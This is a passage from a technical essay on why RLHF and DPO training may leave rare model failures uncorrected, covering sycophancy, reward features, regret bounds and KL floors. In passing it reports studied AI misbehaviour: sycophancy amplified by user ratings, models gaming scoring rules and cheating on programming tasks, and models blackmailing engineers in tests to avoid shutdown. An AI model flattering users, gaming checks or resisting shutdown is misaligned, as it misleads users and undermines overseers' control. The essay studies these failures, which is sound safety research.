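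OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers.

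The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training signal. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Thumbs ratings judge one response at a time and come from users, not paid raters, so this case doesn't directly test preference comparisons. But both kinds of feedback reward a fault if the people giving the feedback like it.

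Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the mechanism for comparisons. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a user's false belief, and divide the responses to each prompt into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The informative pairs for this fault are mixed, with one response of each kind.

The paper's first result is that, for a fixed reward, training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When β is large and training changes the policy only slightly, comparing the average rewards is enough. When β is small, the few responses with the highest rewards mostly determine the average of e^(r/β).

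They then show how the average reward depends on the raters' preferences. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and labels are unlimited, agreeing responses receive the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair are positive on average. Winning a majority of these comparisons is not enough, because a few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the other response can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer the agreeing one.

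In the earlier example with obvious and hidden faults, training can increase the failure rate even though faulty responses receive a lower reward on average. Their average log-odds is 0.3 × (−2.94) + 0.7 × 0.41, or about −0.60. At β = 2, training reduces the failure rate by about 7%. At β = 0.2, it increases the rate more than fivefold, because the hidden faults have the highest rewards. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect an improvement in both cases.

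To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses per prompt from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased it on the others.

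The generated responses may not be typical, since the researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree. But the second test used the model's ordinary responses, and the scores still predicted the direction of change.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that sycophancy may be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the responses, because a rater who shares the false belief will see agreement as correct. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Bai and colleagues' crowdworker comparisons both came from people rating responses to their own prompts.

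They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

λ = β · log(average of e^(r/β) for agreeing responses / average of e^(r/β) for correcting responses)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. In the running example at d = 10%, the formula gives a penalty of 0.18, which cancels the reward the fault gained from inattentive raters. The failure rate then stays at 1,000 a day instead of rising to 2,500. Reducing it below 1,000 requires a larger penalty. In either case, the developer needs a detector that can recognise the fault when the raters can't.

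## How an update reaches responses nobody compared

A language model produces all its responses from the same parameters, so training on a comparison of two responses also changes the probability of others that no rater has seen. The counts so far leave out this effect, because they cover only what a model can learn about a fault from pairs that contain it. If these side effects make other faults less likely, a developer doesn't have to sample every fault to correct it. This is the best reason to expect that training will fix many rare failures.

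### Rude answers, threats and one drug

Suppose a reward model scores each response with three features:

r = w₁ · hostility + w₂ · exactness + w₃ · wrong dose

Hostility is 0 for a polite answer, 1 for a mildly rude one and 3 for a threat. Exactness is 1 if the answer states a precise figure. The last feature is 1 only if the answer gives the wrong dose of one particular drug. All three weights start at zero.

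In thousands of comparisons between a polite and a rude answer, raters prefer the polite one 73% of the time, so the reward model learns w₁ = −1. No pair contains a threat, but a threat has a hostility of 3, so the reward model scores it 3 points below a polite answer. At β = 0.2, the exact solution multiplies the odds of a rude answer against a polite one by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. It multiplies the odds of a threat against a polite answer by e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0000003, so the model practically stops making threats.

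No pair contains the wrong dose either. A comparison changes each weight in proportion to how much the two responses differ in that weight's feature. The paired responses never differ in w₃'s feature, so w₃ stays at zero however many comparisons the developer collects. The odds between the right and the wrong dose therefore stay the same as under the reference policy.

Shared features can also make bad responses more likely. Suppose raters prefer answers with exact figures 62% of the time, which gives w₂ = 0.5. The odds that the model gives the wrong dose rather than advising the patient to ask a pharmacist then rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. The odds of the wrong dose against the right dose don't change, because both are exact. If the model used to send most patients to a pharmacist, wrong doses become more common, although no rater chose one.

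Nobody assigns the features in a real network. What the model learned earlier determines whether a dosing error resembles other careless answers or is separate from them, like w₃.

### Where the human labels stop

Training methods differ in which updates use human labels.

| Step | What drives the update |
|---|---|
| Fitting a reward model | Human labels on compared responses |
| Updating the policy with PPO or GRPO | Reward-model scores of newly sampled responses |
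| Offline DPO | Labels on a fixed set of comparisons |
| Online DPO with human raters | Human labels on fresh comparisons |
| Online or iterative DPO with a reward model as rater | Reward-model scores, converted into labels |

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-stage method in which the labels affect the policy only through the reward model. The policy stage can sample far more responses than people could label. In the running example, a million samples would contain about 100 copies of the dangerous dose. But if the reward model has w₃ = 0, it scores all 100 as if they were sound answers.

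The policy also has shared parameters of its own, so a correction can spread there even if the reward model has learned nothing about the fault. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive how this works for a simple policy. Each response y has a logit, the score that the policy converts into a probability, and the logit is a weighted sum of the response's features φ(y). Policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, then changes the logit at the rate

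π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all other responses z. A is the advantage, a response's reward minus the policy's average reward, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is large when two responses have similar features. The first term is what the model learns about y from y itself, and the second is what it learns from everything else.

Suppose 10% of answers are rude, one in 10,000 is a threat, and the rest are polite. With hostility as the only feature and the rewards above, a threat's own term is 0.0001 × (−2.9) × 9, or about −0.003. The rude answers contribute 0.1 × (−0.9) × 3 = −0.27, about 100 times as much. Training that cuts rudeness from 50% to 1% would make threats about a million times rarer relative to polite answers, even if the reward model did not penalize threats.

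### The signal from a failure's own samples

The wrong dose gets no such help, so only the first term matters. Take a policy with two responses, a faulty one with probability p and a sound one with probability 1 − p, whose rewards differ by c. The average reward is c · p below that of the sound response, so the faulty response has an advantage of −c(1 − p). If it has a feature of its own with length 1, its logit falls at the rate

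c · p(1 − p)

This is proportional to 2p(1 − p), the share of informative pairs, because policy gradient also learns from the contrast between the two responses. A change in the logit changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same product again:

dp/dt = −c · p²(1 − p)²

When p is small, this is close to −c · p², and the solution is

1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + c · t

The failure rate therefore falls roughly as 1/t. The next table gives the training time, in units of 1/c, needed to bring a fault's rate down from 50%.

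| Failure rate reached | Training time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 |

Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about nine times as long as all the training before it.

A rare fault starts in the slow part of this curve. In the 108 units it takes for a common fault to fall from 50% to 1%, dangerous doses would fall from 1,000 a day to 989. If a dangerous dose were ten times as bad as the common fault, the number would fall to 902.

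Shang and colleagues' equation assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and no KL penalty. With sampling, the average signal is the same but is concentrated in a few batches. At 512 responses per batch, about one batch in 20 would contain the dangerous dose. The KL penalty slows the decline further, because it offsets more of c as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The exact solution from the first section gives the failure rate where training would eventually settle, but a real run may stop long before reaching it.

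Shang and colleagues also prove that reward errors on improbable responses hardly affect the trained policy for a limited time. If two reward functions differ only on such responses, the policies trained on them stay close together during that time, even when every possible response enters the gradient. They call these errors benign, which is reasonable for average performance. But two policies whose probabilities differ by only 0.0001 could still differ by 1,000 dangerous doses a day if each gives 10 million responses a day.

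The guarantee also weakens with training time. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores the dangerous dose c points above a sound answer. The equation then has the opposite sign, and 1/p falls by c · t. The failure rate doubles after 5,000 units, reaches 1 in 1,000 after 9,000, and passes 50% shortly after 10,000. A developer who stopped at 5,000 would see little sign that further training would make the failure common.

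Faults can also become more common when the reward model ranks them correctly, because an update favors responses that score above the policy's current average. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best response was less likely at the start. An answer with a moderate fault could become more common in the same way if most alternatives were worse.

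### Other update rules

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares how much weight different training rules give a prompt, depending on how often the model succeeds at it. The table restates those weights in terms of the failure rate p, and applies to tasks where a response is either right or wrong. Its last column follows from the same calculation as the 1/t decline.

| Rule | Weight | Weight at p = 1 in 10,000 | Total training needed to go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
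|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 / (1 − p) | 1.0001 | 10 times |
| MaxRL | (1 − p^T) / (1 − p) | about 1 | 10 times |
| GRPO with very large groups | 1 / √(p(1 − p)) | 100 | 3.2 times |

MaxRL, the paper's method, gives rare successes more weight, and T grows with the number of samples per prompt. MaxRL adds almost no weight to rare failures, which occur on prompts that the model nearly always gets right.

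GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right. The paper suggests that the resulting extra weight on easy prompts may reduce diversity, but it also helps correct rare failures. This advantage is limited in practice because the formula assumes groups large enough to contain failures regularly. In a group of eight with one failure, dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal about threefold, however rare the failure is overall. The 1/t decline then returns, but about three times as fast.

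Offline DPO behaves differently if its dataset contains the fault. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by β · σ(−β · margin). The margin is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference policy does. This weight doesn't shrink merely because the rejected response has become rare. For the two-response policy, each pass over an informative pair initially lowers the log-odds of the fault by about the same amount, so p falls exponentially until the implied reward starts to fit the labels. If the developer replaces the pairs with fresh samples each round, informative pairs become rarer as p falls, and the 1/t decline returns.

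### Probability that DPO moves outside its data

Offline DPO can also raise the probability of responses that its dataset doesn't contain, because its loss constrains the odds between the chosen and rejected responses but not their total probability. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy produces A and B about half the time each and C almost never, and raters prefer A to B 73% of the time. A policy that produces A 73% of the time, B 27% and C almost never fits these labels as well as one that produces A 0.73% of the time, B 0.27% and C 99%.

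| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 73% | 27% | almost 0 |
| Second policy | 7.3% | 2.7% | 90% |

No comparison contains C, so it could be a good answer, a dangerous dose or nonsense.

In 2024, Song and colleagues proved that this can happen even if the reward that DPO implies is nearly right for every response in the data. In a version of their example with β = 0.1, an implied reward that is 0.1 too low for both A and B reduces their probabilities to 37% of the correct values, and the remaining 63% goes to C. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but DPO applies it only through the responses in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning applies it whenever the current policy produces C. Song and colleagues express this difference as a condition on coverage, which the next section discusses.

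They ran two simulations to see where the probability goes.

- In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and DPO learned from 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50. Its probability rose, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Reinforcement learning with a reward model had the same effect.
- In the second, 500 responses had no features in common, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although nothing in the data indicated whether those responses were good.

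Shared features thus determined whether the shift was useful. Song and colleagues also proposed hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty measured on unlabelled samples from the current policy. On a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence to the reference policy from 44.9 to 27.1 and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. The penalty limits drift towards unseen responses but adds no information about which of them are dangerous.

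The probability of a response that is absent from the preference data can still change, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. Two later papers seem to disagree, though they are right that no label directly compares such a response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that an absent response gets no preference signal, and that DPO doesn't update the policy there. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly argues that DPO has no mechanism for making an absent good response more likely.

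For example, suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 60% and an absent one 30%. A step that raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected logit by 1 changes these to 34%, 28% and 38%. The absent response gains 8 points although its logit hasn't changed. If the chosen response had started at 60% and the rejected one at 10%, the same step would have lowered the absent response to 15%.

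Measurements on trained models suggest that much of the displaced probability goes to responses the model already favours.

- *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and found that it gradually fell during DPO training. The paper attributes this partly to the loss itself, as well as to the use of fixed data.
- *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that both responses can become less likely in a 410-million-parameter model, while probability concentrates on outputs in which the model was already confident. Responses that were already improbable were suppressed disproportionately.
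- *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled 500 responses from a model with half a billion parameters, then trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones. The model's single most likely response was in neither set, but its probability rose too.

These models are small, and the pattern may not hold for large ones. If it does, offline DPO would tend to make rare faults rarer, even when no feedback identifies them as faults. It could also make a fault more common if the model's most probable answers contain it.

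### When good behaviour in chat carries over

The evidence on broader generalisation is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) describes a case where it largely failed. Most of Claude 4's alignment training was chat-based RLHF without tool use, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but was not enough when the model acted as an agent. In the technical version of the report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that in earlier tests, models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

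To investigate the cause, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its training on a smaller model. The rate of harmful actions in the agentic test fell only slightly and levelled off early. This would be expected if chat and agentic behaviour share only some features, because once the model behaves well in chat, further chat training would change little that could carry over to agentic tasks. The evidence is Anthropic's account of its own model on one kind of test, but Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

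Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report the opposite in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to teach widely applicable beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Because the scenarios were designed for breadth, the result doesn't show that the effects of ordinary chat comparisons would spread as far. Benchmark scores can also rise while a fault that appears once in 10,000 responses remains unchanged.

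Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found both patterns in one model. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short written constitution that included rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. The training combined synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. The trained model answered fewer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems and exploited flawed scoring rules less often in single-turn tasks. But it cheated about as often as before on agentic programming tasks, and two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often in an agentic misalignment test.

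They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. The next table gives the share of disguised requests in a separate test set that received seriously harmful answers.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 82% | about the same as the next row |
| Trained on the constitution | 60% | about the same as the row above |
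| Trained on the constitution, which judges still rewarded on other prompts | not given here | 65% |

The original model had started at 8%. Training on the constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and rewarding good behaviour on other prompts didn't preserve it on the disguised ones. A version trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule wasn't responsible for the delay. The new behaviour also stayed fairly local, spreading somewhat to harmful requests written as code but barely to requests framed as a story or introduced with "Hypothetically". Because the experiment actively rewarded the bad behaviour, it is a harder test than one in which training merely overlooks a fault.

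An update's effects can also stay mostly within one subject. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) gave a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores fell only from about 65% to 62% on general knowledge and from 79% to 77% on instruction following. With random rewards on 10,000 mixed prompts, all three scores collapsed. This is only indirect evidence about corrections, because random rewards don't consistently favor any behavior, but it suggests that the range of prompts strongly affects how far an update reaches.

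The same paper tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a behaviour it almost never shows. The task was to produce a particular film quotation, and only a complete match earned a reward.

| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

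Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. The p(1 − p) signal explains this pattern, because the signal from a rare success grows stronger as the success becomes more common. When training instead makes a rare failure rarer, the signal weakens, so the experiment is only an analogy for removing faults.

On one competition mathematics problem, a Qwen2.5 model improved from 3.9% to 10.2% when only correct final answers earned a reward, and to 92.2% when a judge also gave partial credit for correct intermediate steps. These steps act as shared features because they let the model learn from responses that fall short of the target. But a version that Clay and colleagues had first trained to avoid the answer still never reached it, even though its partial credit rose.

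Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can also backfire. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints at once. When one was much easier at the start, rewarding each constraint separately could lead the model to learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. Similarly, a developer may hope that feedback on common faults will also remove rare ones, but the model may correct only the common ones.

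How far an update generalizes also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and the models could still adopt different values. Two developers could therefore train on the same comparisons but correct different unseen failures.

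## What the regret bounds guarantee about rare failures

A regret bound limits how far a learner can fall short of the best policy over a given number of comparisons. Researchers have proved several for RLHF. One result shows that passive sampling can make no progress for more than 100,000 rounds, while two others show that similar methods learn quickly. These results are compatible because the penalty for a poor starting policy appears in a different place in each. None of them guarantees much about a failure that is already rare.

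### Coverage of the best policy

Most of these results depend on coverage. A simple measure compares a target policy π with the reference policy:

C = max over prompts x and responses y of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

If the target policy gives some answer half the time and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 responses, C is at least 5,000. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret C as roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy to get a good one by chance. If rewards span a range of R points, C for the best policy is at most e^(R/β).

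Coverage also explains why offline DPO can shift probability to responses outside its data. Song and colleagues show that offline DPO needs data covering every policy it might produce, whereas reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies near the reference policy.

C is large only if the target policy gives some response much more often than the model does. In the running example, the best policy almost never gives the dangerous dose and gives each sound answer very slightly more often, so C is about 1.0001. By this measure, a model that gives 1,000 dangerous doses a day has almost nothing left to learn. If the model instead gave the right dose once in 10,000 responses and the best policy nearly always gave it, C would be about 10,000.

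### When passive sampling misses a good response

Xie and colleagues prove their negative result about online DPO using an example with one prompt and two responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0.5. The reference policy produces A with probability q = e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01. The learner can choose only between the reference policy and the best policy, which produces A almost every time.

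1. The learner starts with the reference policy, so both sampled responses are B with probability (1 − q)².
2. When B is compared with itself, the two terms in the DPO loss cancel. The loss is 0.69 under either policy, so the learner may keep the reference policy.
3. The next round then starts from the same policy. The chance that A is absent from the first 1/(2q) rounds is about 1/e, or 37%.

At β = 0.01, online DPO can therefore go about 134,000 rounds without making progress. Xie and colleagues prove that its policy scores at least 1/8 below the best one during those rounds. The actual shortfall at this β is about 0.375, because always answering A scores 0.875 (1 minus a KL penalty of 0.125), while the reference policy scores 0.5.

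This is the same calculation as the count of informative pairs for a rare fault, except that the rare response is now a good one. On average, one in every 1/(2q) comparisons pairs A with B.

The result depends heavily on β.

| β | How often the reference policy gives A | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, but its effect depends on its size relative to the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 5, the last row would apply at β = 0.1. The proof also requires the learner to break ties in favour of the reference policy.

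XPO escapes after one comparison. The policies have the same DPO loss, so the exploration bonus makes the learner switch to the one that makes B less likely. The next round then compares A with B.

XPO's general guarantee limits the shortfall after T comparisons to roughly

e^(2R) · √(C′ · log(number of candidate policies) / T)

C′ measures coverage under the best possible sampling distribution instead of the reference policy. Sampling A and B equally often would cover both candidate policies in the example, so C′ is at most 2, while C is about 268,000. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a set of candidates that includes the best policy, and a limit on how far any candidate's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. It also assumes the learner finds the exact minimum of XPO's loss. The bonus makes this problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder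 as β shrinks.

### Faster learning after the first batch

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) explains why passive sampling can still do much better than offline training. It analyses online DPO with large batches for policies that depend on a weighted sum of response features, and uses L for the largest distance allowed between the reference policy's weights and the target policy's.

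1. The first batch comes from the reference policy. If it is large enough relative to C, the updated policy is closer to the target.
2. Policies closer to the target cover it better, so a second batch of the same size gives a more accurate estimate.
3. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until the batch size limits it.

In this analysis, C measures how much less, at most, the features vary under a policy within distance L of the target than under the target itself. C may be far smaller than the ratio defined above, but it can still grow exponentially with L.

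Offline training has the reference policy's poor coverage throughout. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, reducing the error in the weights to ε takes this many comparisons:

- offline: C / ε²
- on-policy: the larger of L² / ε² and C · ln(L / ε)

With C = 10,000, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to 1 million and 46,000. At ε = 0.01, they are 100 million and 1 million. The paper's introduction gives the on-policy figure as C · ln(1/ε), which omits the 1/ε² term, though that term is already the larger one at ε = 0.01. On-policy sampling only removes the factor of C from it.

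The theorem assumes exact Bradley-Terry labels and a target policy that the features can represent. It also requires the target policy's own responses to vary in every feature direction, which is a problem for rare faults. Suppose one feature marks only the dangerous dose. If the dose is 1 point worse than a sound answer and β = 0.2, the target policy gives it in about 1 of every 1.5 million responses, so that feature hardly varies. The required batch size grows in inverse proportion to the smallest variation in any feature direction, so it increases as the target policy gets better at avoiding the fault. In this example, the fault alone multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 1.5 million.

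The paper also proposes a method that avoids this condition. It draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses, designed so that the comparisons vary every feature. Two rounds are then enough, and the bound no longer contains C. The final guarantee still allows a large error on the rare fault, because it weights errors by how much the target policy varies in each direction. The method should do better than this guarantee if a feature marks the fault, because the fixed half of each batch would then include the fault.

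### Logarithmic regret without deliberate exploration

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner does not need an exploration bonus. Its algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Have a rater label the pair.
3. Fit a reward model to all the labels so far.
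4. Use the exact solution for that reward model as the next policy.

For rewards between 0 and 1, total regret after T comparisons is at most a constant times

e^(1/β) · D · log(N · T / δ)

N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. D, the Eluder dimension, measures how often a learner that has fitted the earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one.

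The proof uses two effects of the KL penalty. First, the exact solution never raises or lowers a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so the reference policy produces every response that the best policy might use, though perhaps very rarely. Second, the policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the reward model's average squared error. If the reward model's error falls as 1/√t, the shortfall falls as 1/t, and the regret, which is the sum of the shortfalls over T rounds, grows as log T. In ordinary bandit problems, worst-case regret grows as √T. After a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

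Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six possible responses. Regret was only slightly higher without an exploration bonus than with one. But they used β = 1, where e^(1/β) is about 2.7, compared with about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the simulations don't test the small values of β at which exploration should matter most.

### How the results fit together

The two-response example shows why these theorems don't conflict. Suppose we run Wu and colleagues' learner on it with β = 0.01. The first policy is again the reference policy, so nearly every pair contains B twice. A reward model that gives A and B the same score fits these pairs as well as the correct one does. If the learner chooses that model, it keeps the reference policy, and its regret grows by about 0.375 per round, reaching about 50,000 after 134,000 rounds.

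This is far below the bound, because e^(1/β) is about 3 × 10⁴³. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their analysis needs an exponential factor. The example suggests that the analysis needs at least e^(1/(8β)), unless a tie-breaking rule steers the learner away from the reference policy.

The coverage-improvement theorem applies only when batches are large enough relative to C, so it doesn't guarantee progress before A is likely to appear. The example also violates the theorem's condition on the target policy, which almost never produces B.

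| Result | How it samples the pair | Guarantee | Cost of a poor starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative result for online DPO | Both from the current policy | None until A appears | ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds |
| Coverage improvement | Both from the current policy, in batches | Error shrinks by a constant factor each round | Minimum batch size grows with C |
| Greedy sampling | One current, one reference | Regret grows as log T | Factor of e^(1/β) |
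| XPO | One current, one reference, with a bonus | Shortfall falls as 1/√T | A loss that may be hard to minimise |

Foster and colleagues explain why the last problem is hard to avoid. They count the labels an algorithm uses separately from the responses it samples. Deliberate exploration can keep the number of labels small even if the reference policy covers the best policy poorly. But they prove that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model needs, in the worst case, at least about min(C, e^(R/β)) samples. If the reference policy gives the right answer once in a million responses, an algorithm that explores deliberately may need only a few labels but may still have to generate about a million responses.

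Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this. It draws extra samples from the reference policy to narrow the search, then requests labels only for informative responses. It needs a moderate number of labels, and the amount of sampling grows as a power of C. They also prove that changing the training loss, as XPO does, can't in general achieve both if the algorithm explores only with policies from the class it is training.

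The paper's framework uses numerical rewards and policies based on a weighted sum of features, although according to the paper the main algorithms extend to comparisons. The lower bound doesn't apply to a response that a person writes.

### Why a rare bad response hardly affects regret

The negative result for online DPO concerns a rare good response. The result matters for safety when a failure is common and its correction is rare, for example if a model nearly always gives the wrong dose of one drug. The opposite case, a rare bad response, produces the same number of informative pairs, but its regret is very different.

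The next table compares the two at β = 0.05, with 50,000 comparisons and a reward difference of 1 between good and bad responses. It uses KL-regularised regret.

| | 1 good response in 10,000 | 1 bad response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of informative pairs | 10 | 10 |
| Coverage C | about 10,000 | 1.0001 |
| Regret per round if training never changes the policy | 0.54 | 0.000095 |
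| Total regret over 50,000 rounds | about 27,000 | about 5 |

Missing the rare good response adds about 5,700 times as much regret as failing to correct the rare bad one. A learner with low regret must therefore find the good response eventually, but it can leave the bad one uncorrected for a very long time.

In the running example, suppose β = 0.2 and the dangerous dose is 1 point worse than a sound answer. A policy that never corrects it adds about 0.00008 to regret per round. In Wu and colleagues' bound, e^(1/β) is 148. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would allow the learner to leave the fault uncorrected for about 1.9 million comparisons. If a bound requires 1/ε² comparisons to reach a shortfall of ε, ruling out the uncorrected fault would take about 156 million.

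The guarantee doesn't improve when the fault is more severe, because the regret from leaving it uncorrected grows roughly in proportion to the severity, while the bound grows exponentially. If the dose is 10 points worse, the uncorrected fault adds about 12 times as much regret per round, but the factor in the bound rises from e⁵ to e⁵⁰.

If raters notice the dose in the few informative pairs that contain it, training may well make it rarer. But the regret bounds don't guarantee this, and a developer can't infer from low regret that it has happened.

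The worst-prompt measure of Das and colleagues doesn't help either if the fault appears at random among the responses to every prompt.

### The failure rate that the KL penalty preserves

A policy with zero regret can still produce failures, because the objective includes the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues' limit on how far the exact solution can change a response's probability applies to decreases as well as increases. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy keeps at least e^(−1/β) of a response's original probability, however bad the response is.

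| β | Share of the original failure rate that remains | Failures per day in the running example | e^(1/β) in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 368 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 135 | 7.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 7 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | one every 22 days | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | one every 1,300 years | 485 million |

At β = 0.2, a perfectly trained model would still give about seven dangerous doses a day. These add nothing to regret, because regret is measured against the best policy, which gives them too. A smaller β reduces the number of dangerous doses but weakens the bound by the same factor, since halving the failures that the best policy retains doubles e^(1/β).

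The floor depends on the range of rewards as well as on β. Under the Bradley-Terry model, rewards between 0 and 1 imply that raters prefer the best response to the worst only 73% of the time. Raters who notice a lethal dose would reject it far more often. If they reject it 95% of the time, as assumed earlier, the best policy for β = 0.2 gives the dose only about once every seven years, but the factor in the regret bound rises from 148 to about 2.5 million.

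The KL penalty itself is therefore a minor problem for serious faults that raters reliably notice. The floor matters more for faults that raters only mildly dislike.

### Low-stakes settings and catastrophes

Whether a guarantee about average performance is enough depends on how much a single failure matters. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, only average behaviour counts, taken over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain the model. He contrasts this with catastrophes, failures so bad that even one is unacceptable.

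Regret is a good measure in low-stakes settings. For example, a clumsy opening sentence that appears in one of every 10,000 responses does very little harm if left uncorrected. If a later update makes it common, new comparisons will contain many informative pairs, and training can reduce it again, provided raters notice it.

For a catastrophe, the required failure rate is far lower. A model that writes 10 million responses a day writes about 3.65 billion a year, so a 95% chance of a year without a failure requires a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100 billion. If each failure adds 1 point to the shortfall, failures at that rate raise the average shortfall by only 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A bound that requires 1/ε² comparisons would need about 5 × 10²¹ to guarantee that accuracy. The largest collection mentioned so far, Meta's for Llama 2, has about 1.4 million.

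In principle, a large enough penalty would make low regret incompatible with leaving a rare failure uncorrected. If a lethal answer reduced the reward by 10,000 points, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would lower the average reward by one point, and a learner with low regret would have to correct it. This is a good reason to set the penalty for known catastrophes separately from the labels, since a penalty that large can't be inferred from saturated labels. But a larger penalty doesn't make the failure appear in more comparisons.

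It is also unclear whether even one dangerous dose is too many or whether the aim should be to reduce how often they occur. One wrong answer may kill a patient. But a developer might aim to lower the rate, as carmakers do with accidents, especially if a pharmacist checks most doses before anyone takes them. Those checks could make a single wrong answer much less dangerous, but 1,000 a day would still be unacceptable.

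Retraining time matters too. If a developer discovers the fault on the day of release and needs a week to collect comparisons and update the model, users receive about 7,000 dangerous doses in the meantime, even though the average regret over several years might still be very low.

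## Bringing missed failures into the comparisons and checking the result

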